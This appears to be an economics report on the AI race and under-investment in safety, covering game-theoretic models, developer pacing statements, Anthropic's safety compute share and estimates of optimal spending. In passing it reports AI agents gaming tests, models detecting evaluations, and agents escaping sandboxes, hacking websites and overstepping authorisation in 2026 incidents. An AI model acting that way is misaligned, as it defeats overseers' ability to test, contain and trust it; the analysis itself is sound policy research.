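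People disagree about which game describes the AI race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that would each lose too much by slowing down alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the label because, in a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the race between countries as a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice if each side can rely on the other.

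Whether competing companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what their decision-makers have to lose. Suppose that accelerating adds five percentage points to the risk of extinction, and that coming second is worth nothing. Owners who consider only the value of their shares would accelerate if it raised their chance of winning from 50% to 53%, so they are almost certainly in a prisoner's dilemma. A founder who has $23 billion in shares and values his own life at $100 billion would hold back unless accelerating raised his chance of winning above about 64%. Founders' fear for their own lives could therefore make restraint stable where ordinary shareholders would race, provided that each founder trusted the others.

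Restraint is also easier if the race lasts a long time. Abraham and colleagues consider a version with many rounds, in which each country earns something from ordinary AI until one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the mental work people do. Each country threatens to race permanently if the other races once. If c is again 10, and each country earns 3 a round when both are cautious, 2 when both race, and 5 when it races alone, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 40%. Above that, the race will probably end before the punishment has much effect. Danger that accumulates over time may help in a different way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding it to his model could create conditions for cooperation.

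### When safety costs little performance

Rivalry does less harm if a safer system is also a better product. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it may also make safety harder to achieve. In the model, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by θ%.

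When θ is zero or negative, developers face little or no "safety tax". Jensen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe.

Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If a developer with a 2% risk of disaster doubles both budgets, its risk falls to 1.4% if θ is 0, stays at 2% if θ is 1, and rises to 2.8% if θ is 2. Cheaper computing power would likewise make identical developers safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1.

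The value of θ also affects which developer a government should help. If θ is low, helping a weaker developer catch up does little damage, because evenly matched rivals still take precautions. If θ is high, closing the gap makes both take fewer precautions, so it is better to subsidise the more productive one. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, and so can helping a developer only slightly more worried about safety than its rivals.

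Jensen and colleagues think a substantial trade-off between safety and performance is probably more realistic. The trade-off may be small for faults that customers notice, such as a model that ignores instructions. It is likely to be larger for tests that look for hidden deception, which take time and give customers nothing they can see. Nobody appears to have measured θ for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

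### When each investor is too small to matter

One of four developers can noticeably change the total risk, unlike one of the thousands of firms that use AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, models investors who treat the risk they share as fixed because a single firm has so little effect on it. In the model, AI agents divert some of the firms' AI capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the work it was meant to check. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a loss that hits every firm.

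Market prices partly limit how much AI capacity agents divert from useful work. When agents divert more, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms hire less and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, and because the agents care partly about profit, they return some capacity to useful work. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect because agents expect their firms to keep less of their profits, while they value passing the test as much as before.

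Each investor also treats wages as fixed. When they all expand at once, wages and risk both rise, which leads agents to divert more. Investors can therefore install too much capacity. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best.

Adding another industry can reverse this result. Suppose one industry makes software, another makes devices, and people need both. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws the software makers' agents back to useful work. In Pinter's example, agents in one industry divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. Expanding the second industry reduces total diversion, so people would be better off if investors put more into it. A small tax on AI capacity in that industry alone would do harm. A small tax on both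 industries would still help, as it did under all 27 sets of assumptions he tried about the agents' rewards.

Pinter also lets firms pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make cheating harder. Verification reduces diversion, but more verification doesn't always leave people better off. When every firm verifies more, production and wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. Firms would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common risk, but with a common risk they could buy too much or too little. In his one-industry model, moving a little money from new AI capacity to verification helps, because it reduces diversion and risk without lowering useful output. This suggests that a government should be wary of requiring more safety checks while letting developers expand as fast as before.

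Pinter asked four AI models for plausible numbers to see how large these effects might be. Their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1% to 1.3%. He recognises that the models' guesses are weak evidence, and some of their more pessimistic scenarios gave a chance of loss above 60%.

### Whether developers ask for collective restraint

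Barnett proposed a test of Shulman's account. If developers wanted to slow down and only rivalry stopped them, they would lobby for measures that slowed everyone, and move as fast as they could in the meantime. Barnett knew of no such lobbying when he wrote, and took this as a sign that developers didn't want a much slower pace.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists the Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark among the signatories. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the statement as a request for help slowing AI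 down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. thezvi interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, because it thinks the rest of the plan will work only if the whole industry takes part. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to "close the loop", or use AI to build better AI. That is hard to reconcile with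 Amodei's promise, on the day the company went public, to take as long as necessary.

In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### What the requests show about developers' motives

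This is close to what Barnett said he would expect if Shulman were right. Developers' leaders called for a slowdown that would apply to everyone but kept building, although OpenAI paused some training on its own after safety incidents. Anthropic's new policy also fits the replacement case, since a company with a large lead can pause without losing first place to a rival. A less charitable explanation is that the original pledge was easy to make while the company didn't expect to have to keep it.

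The July statement didn't commit anyone to much either, and the companies gave up nothing by signing it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The Next Web notes that the same companies had championed openness only days earlier. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the developers to agree among themselves on a pacing framework and set it up immediately.

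A developer could also want everyone to slow down for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. If four companies each spend $100 billion a year on computing power mainly to keep up with one another, an agreement to halve that spending would save each of them $50 billion a year without changing who is ahead. A slowdown would also protect the current leaders from newcomers. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the practice of training a model on the output of another developer's model, shortly before the July statement. Such a crackdown would mostly hurt companies that are behind. Lobbying for restraint is therefore weaker evidence of a safety motive than Barnett's test assumes.

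Developers who now believe that a slower pace would be better say they can't adopt it alone. This is the gap between individual and collective interests that Barnett doubted was large. He could reply that developers changed their minds about the facts, since Axios links the new interest in slowing down to a summer of unsettling advances in AI. If they used to think the danger was small, that would support his explanation that their earlier silence reflected optimism and not a trap, but it wouldn't support his doubts about the gap in 2026.

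A developer could promise to pause once named rivals had accepted the same limits and inspections, which would be better evidence than a petition. If restraint is stable in the sense Abraham and colleagues describe, such promises could be enough to end the race, because a developer that trusted the others to keep their promises would have no reason to break its own. If the race is instead a prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still gain by cheating, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. The July statement asks for governance tools and government support, so its signatories probably don't expect promises alone to hold.

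## What developers spend on safety and what makes them spend it

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, a figure it published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its total spending on safety is unknown. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but gave no amount (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, 2026). Other developers have published less about theirs.

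### What the 6% covers

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, and evaluations test what it can and will do. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capabilities equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

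Anthropic calls the figure conservative. It also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people than on chips (Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The safety share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents, so it must have been below 6% for the rest.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing, so it presumably leaves out the filters that check customers' requests for misuse. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give a hypothetical example of a fuller disclosure. In it, research that does little for capabilities takes 4% of all computing, capabilities research takes 64%, and misuse filters take another 4%. Research that does little for capabilities is therefore about 6% of research computing, similar to Anthropic's figure, but that share omits the filters,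 which use just as much computing.

Anthropic's safety research used very roughly $300 million of computing in the first half of 2026. This estimate assumes that the July week was typical and that research took the same share of computing spending as model training did in 2025. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, cites press reports that $4.1 billion of it, or 56%, went on training models. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion (The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). Even if all of that had gone to research, safety research would have used only $540 million, on the same assumption about the July week.

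If 500 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year, salaries would add $500 million and bring the total to about $1.1 billion a year. The number of safety staff and the cost of each are guesses, so the true total could easily be half or double that.

Anthropic must divide limited funds between computing, talent and safety, according to the prospectus. Cash is probably its least scarce resource, since it had spent little of what it had raised, and computing is harder to get. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue, or $1.82 for every dollar it spent on computing. Moving a dollar's worth of computing from customers to safety research might therefore cost it about $1.82 in sales, although the chips it moved would probably have earned less than average.

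thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. If so, the missing total may say more about its audience than about its budget.

### Comparing developers

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later. OpenAI's data centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a fifth of the 2023 computing power would have been only about 2% of the total two years later.

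Epoch AI also breaks down spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Its categories are research computing, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate line for safety.

Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort OpenAI and Anthropic blog posts and Google DeepMind papers into safety and other work by title. It warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because adding a paper to an index is different from posting on the company's front page. Counting titles also gives a two-page note the same weight as a year-long project. None of these figures shows whether Anthropic spends a larger share on safety than its rivals.

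The comparison would get harder if the numbers had consequences for companies. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their work to make it look harmless, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. Dean and Larsen think careful auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as the safety share that Anthropic reported.

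### Customers, staff and governments

Anthropic told investors that "the market will reward" reliable and trustworthy AI. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions, and Anthropic courts such customers by stressing safety, according to Boston 25 News. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 without long-term contracts, so either could ask for better safeguards and expect Anthropic to respond. Anthropic also saves money by finding faults early. Its prospectus warns that it may have to withdraw or retrain models already in use "at significant expense" (The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

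Customers seem to have cared less about the break-ins of summer 2026. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI disclosed within two months, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Yet Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI from July to September, which thezvi blames on the practical quality of Anthropic's models and a problem with data retention. One quarter is little evidence, and OpenAI might have grown even faster without them, but there is no sign that many customers switched to Anthropic, which had fewer incidents.

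Employees know much more than customers about dangers that haven't yet caused harm. They are also expensive to lose, since Anthropic earned $6.6 million in revenue per employee in the year to September 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month did a lot to spread concern about extinction. Within days, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, though he may already have planned it.

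Pressure from employees who might resign depends on their conscience, because resigning makes them no safer from extinction. People with the same fears can also make opposite decisions about whether to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was still working there when he put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A developer may keep such people by giving them more computing power for their research, or simply by persuading them that their work matters.

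In autumn 2026, fear of regulation was a weaker motive in the United States because President Trump had called the risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Individual governments can still make an incident embarrassing for a developer. OpenAI, for example, apologised to Australia for breaking into government websites and promised a task force with local experts.

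Developers can also respond to the threat of regulation by trying to write the rules. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were drawing up their own auditing standards. When developers spend money on safety to shape the rules, they spend it first on precautions that officials can see.

### How competition can raise safety spending

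Tsoy shows how customers' complaints can lead to safety spending. One provider supplies a language model to m competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, and the agency then pays a penalty or its reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the provider over a fee, chooses how much further safety training to pay for, and finally decides how much to sell.

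An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's safety training and k is the agency's own, both measured in data points. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets how expensive the remaining faults are. β measures how quickly training removes faults. ρ is below one because the provider's data suit the agency's business less well than the agency's own data do.

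Let λ be the price of a data point, and let A be how much the agency's profit rises for each dollar its cost per sale falls. The agency then trains until k + n^ρ reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

If the provider has already done that much, the agency adds nothing.

Competition works through A. An agency with lower costs sells more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The agency counts them as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from them. The A that would maximise the industry's profit is therefore smaller, and the agency's A exceeds it by a factor of

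(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ).

γ measures how similar the agencies' services are. When γ is near 0, the agencies hardly compete and the factor is close to one. With five agencies and γ at 0.8, the factor is 3.7. In that case, if β is 1, each agency aims for 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximize the industry's profit.

That is too much only from the shareholders' point of view. Tsoy also uses a broader benchmark that includes what customers gain from the services they buy. Two competing agencies always train too little by that standard, while the five in the example still train too much. Neither benchmark directly includes the harm that accidents do to customers, so the model doesn't show that real firms are too careful.

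The provider earns money from safety only through its fees. If bargaining gives it half of what each agency gains from the model, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, the provider does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. If it instead charges by the amount of text processed, the five agencies use the model less, the provider collects less of the gain, and it does about an eighth of the best amount. The agencies would pay it to do more if they could act together, but each negotiates its own fee. Tsoy finds similar results if the provider is itself liable for accidents.

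In these examples the provider's shortfall doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the agencies make up the difference. But each agency pays separately for training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

If a developer does too little to prevent a catastrophe, the companies that build on its model can't make up for it. A travel agency can teach its chatbot the rules on refunds, but it can't find out whether the underlying model would deceive its makers or help someone design a virus. It also has little reason to try, since it would bear only a tiny share of the damage. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data.

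### Failures that nobody has seen

An agency whose chatbot has a million conversations a year will notice if its error rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, because it will get 200 complaints instead of 100. But suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and another has a 0.5% chance. After ten years, there is an 86% chance neither has caused one. Customers would then see two perfect records and have no reason to pay more for the safer model.

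Customers could also use test results to judge a model's safety, but the tests are becoming less reliable. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that models may detect when it is evaluating them, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer that listened only to its customers would have its safety researchers work on models ignoring instructions and inventing facts, but not on hidden deception.

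In the airline industry, the market punishes carelessness. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) compared crashes that were the airline's fault with crashes that weren't. Share prices fell significantly after the first kind but not after the second. Investors could evidently tell careless airlines from unlucky ones, and expected the careless ones to lose money through higher insurance premiums and a damaged reputation.

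After a plane crash, investigators examine the wreckage and publish the cause. Passengers can choose another airline the following week, and a careless airline usually survives the crash and loses business. Other airlines see this and have a reason to maintain their own planes.

The AI break-ins of 2026 had some of these features, since the developers could identify which systems were responsible and everyone involved survived. A pandemic might have almost none of them. If its creator had used three companies' models and a university library, investigators might never agree on whose model had made the pandemic possible. The company most at fault might already be bankrupt, so a lower share price would give it no reason to invest in safety. Its rivals might learn from its fate, but only after the pandemic, and they could not learn from an event that caused human extinction.

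### The costly steps of 2026

Developers took several expensive precautions in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. OpenAI paused some training when it found that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had escaped a secure environment and reached the internet. It decided not to resume training the model involved. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and reassigned engineers after discovering that its agents had broken out of a testing space.

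The incident that set off the September pause did little harm, since the model had only asked an outside chatbot a question. Giving up a model over this suggests that OpenAI was worried about something larger, either what the model might do next or the company's reputation after a summer of incidents.

OpenAI hasn't said what its pauses cost. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $1 billion a week. If a pause left a fifth of that computing idle for two weeks, OpenAI would waste nearly $400 million. The waste would be smaller if it used the spare chips to serve customers. In another of Dean and Larsen's invented examples, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its computing to 20% and raises the share that serves customers to 51%.

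OpenAI also acted on a foreseen risk when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model still in development, because of poor results in safety tests. But it had a commercial reason to fix the model before release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done, and business customers would have noticed both faults. Releasing a different model the same month limited OpenAI's loss of revenue.

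Altman said he was keeping OpenAI off the stock market in 2026 because even a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". Postponing the listing delays a large amount of new capital. It may also have been good timing, because the main index of chip company shares had fallen 29% in five weeks that summer.

Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus. This looks like the clearest case of a developer giving up progress before any harm occurred, although security can include preventing theft of the model, which is in the owners' interest anyway.

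Delaying a model can cost a developer far more than safety research. Anthropic says that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, which grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $16.8 billion. If delaying a model by a month also delayed this growth by a month, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion a quarter, more than ten times the estimated cost of its computing for safety research. The true loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep buying the existing models. Still, the potential loss helps explain why Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

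Developers find it easier to act on a foreseen risk when they can still release the model. In 2025, several tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had been attacked with a weapon made this way, but the companies added safeguards before releasing the models.

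## How large the under-investment is likely to be

Anthropic spends perhaps $1.1 billion a year on safety research, and the world perhaps $4 billion. Economists have estimated that society should spend hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars a year. Whether the shortfall is that large depends mostly on the cost of halving the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Jones's benchmark

Jones starts from Covid, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, largely by cutting back their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

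He doesn't claim 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a version of Covid that killed 0.44% of them. The Covid comparison is better evidence of what safety is worth than of what anyone will voluntarily pay for it, because people who stayed home during Covid were protecting themselves, while someone who pays for AI safety mostly protects other people.

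Jones then models a country that faces a single risk of extinction from AI at the end of a ten-year period. One representative person pays the whole cost of safety and gets the whole benefit, so the answer is what society should spend. The earlier condition for the best spending per person can be rewritten in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × v.

As before, ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and δ is the risk that remains. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and an ε of 0.01, the best share to spend on reducing the risk is about 1.8%.

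Jones's main results use the baseline model's formula for δ(x), in which ε changes with spending. He assumes that the initial risk is 1%, that half of it can be removed, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He lowers the value of life to $7.5 million because the average person will be ten years older when the danger arrives. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years.

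| Assumption that changes | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
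| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best safety budget is largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing risk. If spending is ineffective, not much of it is worthwhile, and if it is very effective, a smaller amount is enough.

The last row adds one future generation, as large as the present one. Jones values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so the total at stake triples, and the best level of spending roughly doubles.

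Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and between the two in only about 2%. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk go as high as 10% raised it to 20.7%.

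In Jones's approximation, the best spending is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall to 0.6 if money were a fifth as effective, and to 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%.

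### A problem with the size of Jones's figures

Jones's baseline budget costs more than the resulting safety is worth. At $10 million a life, eliminating the entire half percentage point of risk that can be removed is worth $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP per person each year for ten years. In the baseline, each person pays 15.8% a year, about $134,000 in total, to remove two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth about $33,000.

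The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost. If it used ten years for both, T would drop out of the condition for zero spending. The baseline value would then be 0.3 instead of 3, and optimal spending would be zero. In a rough recalculation over Jones's ranges of values, optimal spending is zero in about four-fifths of the simulations, instead of a third.

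The paper's simpler arithmetic doesn't have this problem. If each person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, society could spend 5% of GDP a year for twenty years. But it should spend that much only if the money can remove the entire risk.

The case for spending at least 1% of GDP a year therefore depends on how much it costs to reduce risk. In Jones's baseline, each halving of the removable risk costs a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion. With his 1% risk, half of it removable, and American lives valued at $10 million each, spending 1% of GDP or more for ten years is right if each halving costs between about $0.7 trillion and $10 trillion. Below that range, a smaller budget removes nearly all the removable risk, and above about $12 trillion, no safety spending is worthwhile. The best budget never exceeds about 2.2% of GDP a year, though this limit rises in proportion to the initial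 risk. It would be several times higher at the 5% or 10% risk that AI researchers gave in the survey.

### What people would give up to avoid doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a different argument to reach an even stronger conclusion. They consider an AI that does every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the important decisions. It could cause extinction because its goals conflict with human survival from the start, or because they come to conflict with it later, when nobody can correct them. If each failure has a 10% chance, the total risk is 19%, because the later failure matters only in the 90% of cases where people survive the takeover.

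Growiec and Prettner ask what risk of immediate extinction a government acting for everyone should accept in return for economic growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. At a discount rate of 3%, the government should accept a risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, but only 0.28% if γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but their table and discussion both have 0.28%.) If γ is 2, the limit is about one in 87,000.

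The 0.28% limit is sensitive to the level of consumption at which life has no value. The published results imply that people start with about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, they already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that money could ever bring them, so growth can add almost nothing. If people start with only 47 times that level, for example if they consume $47,000 a year and life has no value at $1,000, the same formula gives a limit of about 9%.

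Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much people would pay to make the AI completely safe if nobody could stop its development. They use γ = 1, which gives the lowest figures. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Even if the chances of early and late failure are only 1% each, which they associate with the AI researcher and sceptic Yann LeCun, people would give up about 25% at the same rates of growth and discounting.

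These shares are much larger than Jones's partly because they are taken from consumption that grows by 30% a year. Someone who gives up 87.5% of that consumption reaches any given standard of living about seven years later. The sacrifice is large at first but small after a few decades, so the 87.5% figure is a poor guide to what share of today's GDP to spend.

The payment is also for guaranteed safety, which nobody can currently buy. Growiec and Prettner call present under-investment "colossal" because actual spending is close to zero percent of GDP, but their model does not include how spending affects risk. It therefore shows only that safety would be worth an enormous amount if money could buy it.

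### The shortfall of a single developer

Jones's and Growiec and Prettner's models describe what society should want, so the developer's side has to come from the baseline model. Suppose money can eventually remove all the risk:

δ(x) = δ0e^(−αx).

The owners' condition becomes αδ0e^(−αx)V = 1, which gives

x = ln(αδ0V)/α,

or zero if αδ0V is below 1. Society's best spending has V + H in place of V, and the gap between them is the same as in the baseline model. Since ln 2/α is the cost of halving the risk, the gap is easier to read as a number of halvings:

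gap = log₂((V + H)/V) × the cost of one halving.

For a developer worth $1 trillion, with American lives valued at $3,400 trillion, the owners stop reducing risk 11.7 halvings too early. Suppose the initial risk is 5% and each $10 billion spent halves it. The owners then spend $18 billion, which leaves a risk of 1.4%. Society would want them to spend $135 billion, or 7.5 times as much. That would leave a risk of 0.0004%, or about one in 236,000, which is 3,400 times lower.

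The next table changes these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption that changes | Owners spend | Society would spend | Risk the owners leave | Risk society would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18 billion | $135 billion | 1.4% | 0.0004% |
| Initial risk is 1% | $0 | $112 billion | 1% | 0.0004% |
| Initial risk is 10% | $28 billion | $145 billion | 1.4% | 0.0004% |
| Money can remove only half the risk | $8 billion | $125 billion | 3.9% | 2.5% |
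| Each halving costs $1 billion | $5 billion | $17 billion | 0.14% | 0.00004% |
| Each halving costs $100 billion | $0 | $1,020 billion | 5% | 0.004% |
| The owners have $2 trillion to lose | $28 billion | $135 billion | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| American lives are worth $255 trillion, as asteroid spending implies | $18 billion | $98 billion | 1.4% | 0.006% |
| All lives in the world are worth $10 million each | $18 billion | $181 billion | 1.4% | 0.00002% |
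| A pandemic that costs others $13 trillion | $18 billion | $56 billion | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The size of the under-investment depends much more on the cost of halving the risk than on the value placed on life, because the under-investment is proportional to that cost. Counting everyone in the world equally multiplies the external loss by 24 but raises the optimal spending for society by only a third.

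The initial risk has little effect on the gap. As long as the owners spend something, a higher risk adds the same amount to their budget and to society's, so the gap stays at $117 billion. Below a risk of 1.44%, the owners spend nothing, and society would have to fund the whole amount some other way.

There is also a limit to what owners will spend, however effective the spending is. The formula for x reaches its maximum, δ0V/e, when αδ0V equals e (about 2.7). With $1 trillion at stake and a 5% risk, that maximum is $18.4 billion, so the owners in the first row are already close to it. They would spend less if safety were cheaper, and nothing once each halving of the risk cost more than $35 billion. Society's limit in the same example is about $63 trillion, though people would become too poor to pay $10 million per life long before they reached it.

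When the owners stop spending on reducing the risk, the next dollar would prevent about $3,400 of expected loss. The full $117 billion that they don't spend would prevent $49 trillion.

These figures assume that the developer is the only source of the risk, and they count only the value of its shares. They leave out the presence of rivals, which may reduce the developer's spending on lowering the risk, and the founders' fear for their own lives, which may increase that spending.

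### What the world spends on AI safety

Most published totals of spending on AI safety count donations and leave out what developers spend. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million in 2020. The overview's own total covers only research on the dangers of advanced AI, such as extinction. It would be much larger if it included work on privacy or toxic language.

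*AI safety funder bulletin* gives 2025 figures for most of the large donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has typically given $30 million to $40 million a year. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than three times what it gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor, but not all of its grants are public. Together, these donors probably gave at least $200 million in 2025.

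Donations rose sharply in 2026. Longview directed about $177 million in the first half of the year, and Coefficient is more than doubling its giving. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, including AI safety. A reasonable guess for the total from all donors in 2026 is $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion. By the bulletin's own account, many of its figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another.

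Developers probably spend more on safety than donors. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each spend as much as the $1.1 billion estimated for Anthropic, the three together spend $3.3 billion, which brings the world total to around $4 billion. The true total could easily be $2 billion or $8 billion, and this estimate leaves out government spending. Goldman Sachs projects $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, so safety spending is about 40 cents for every $100 of AI investment.

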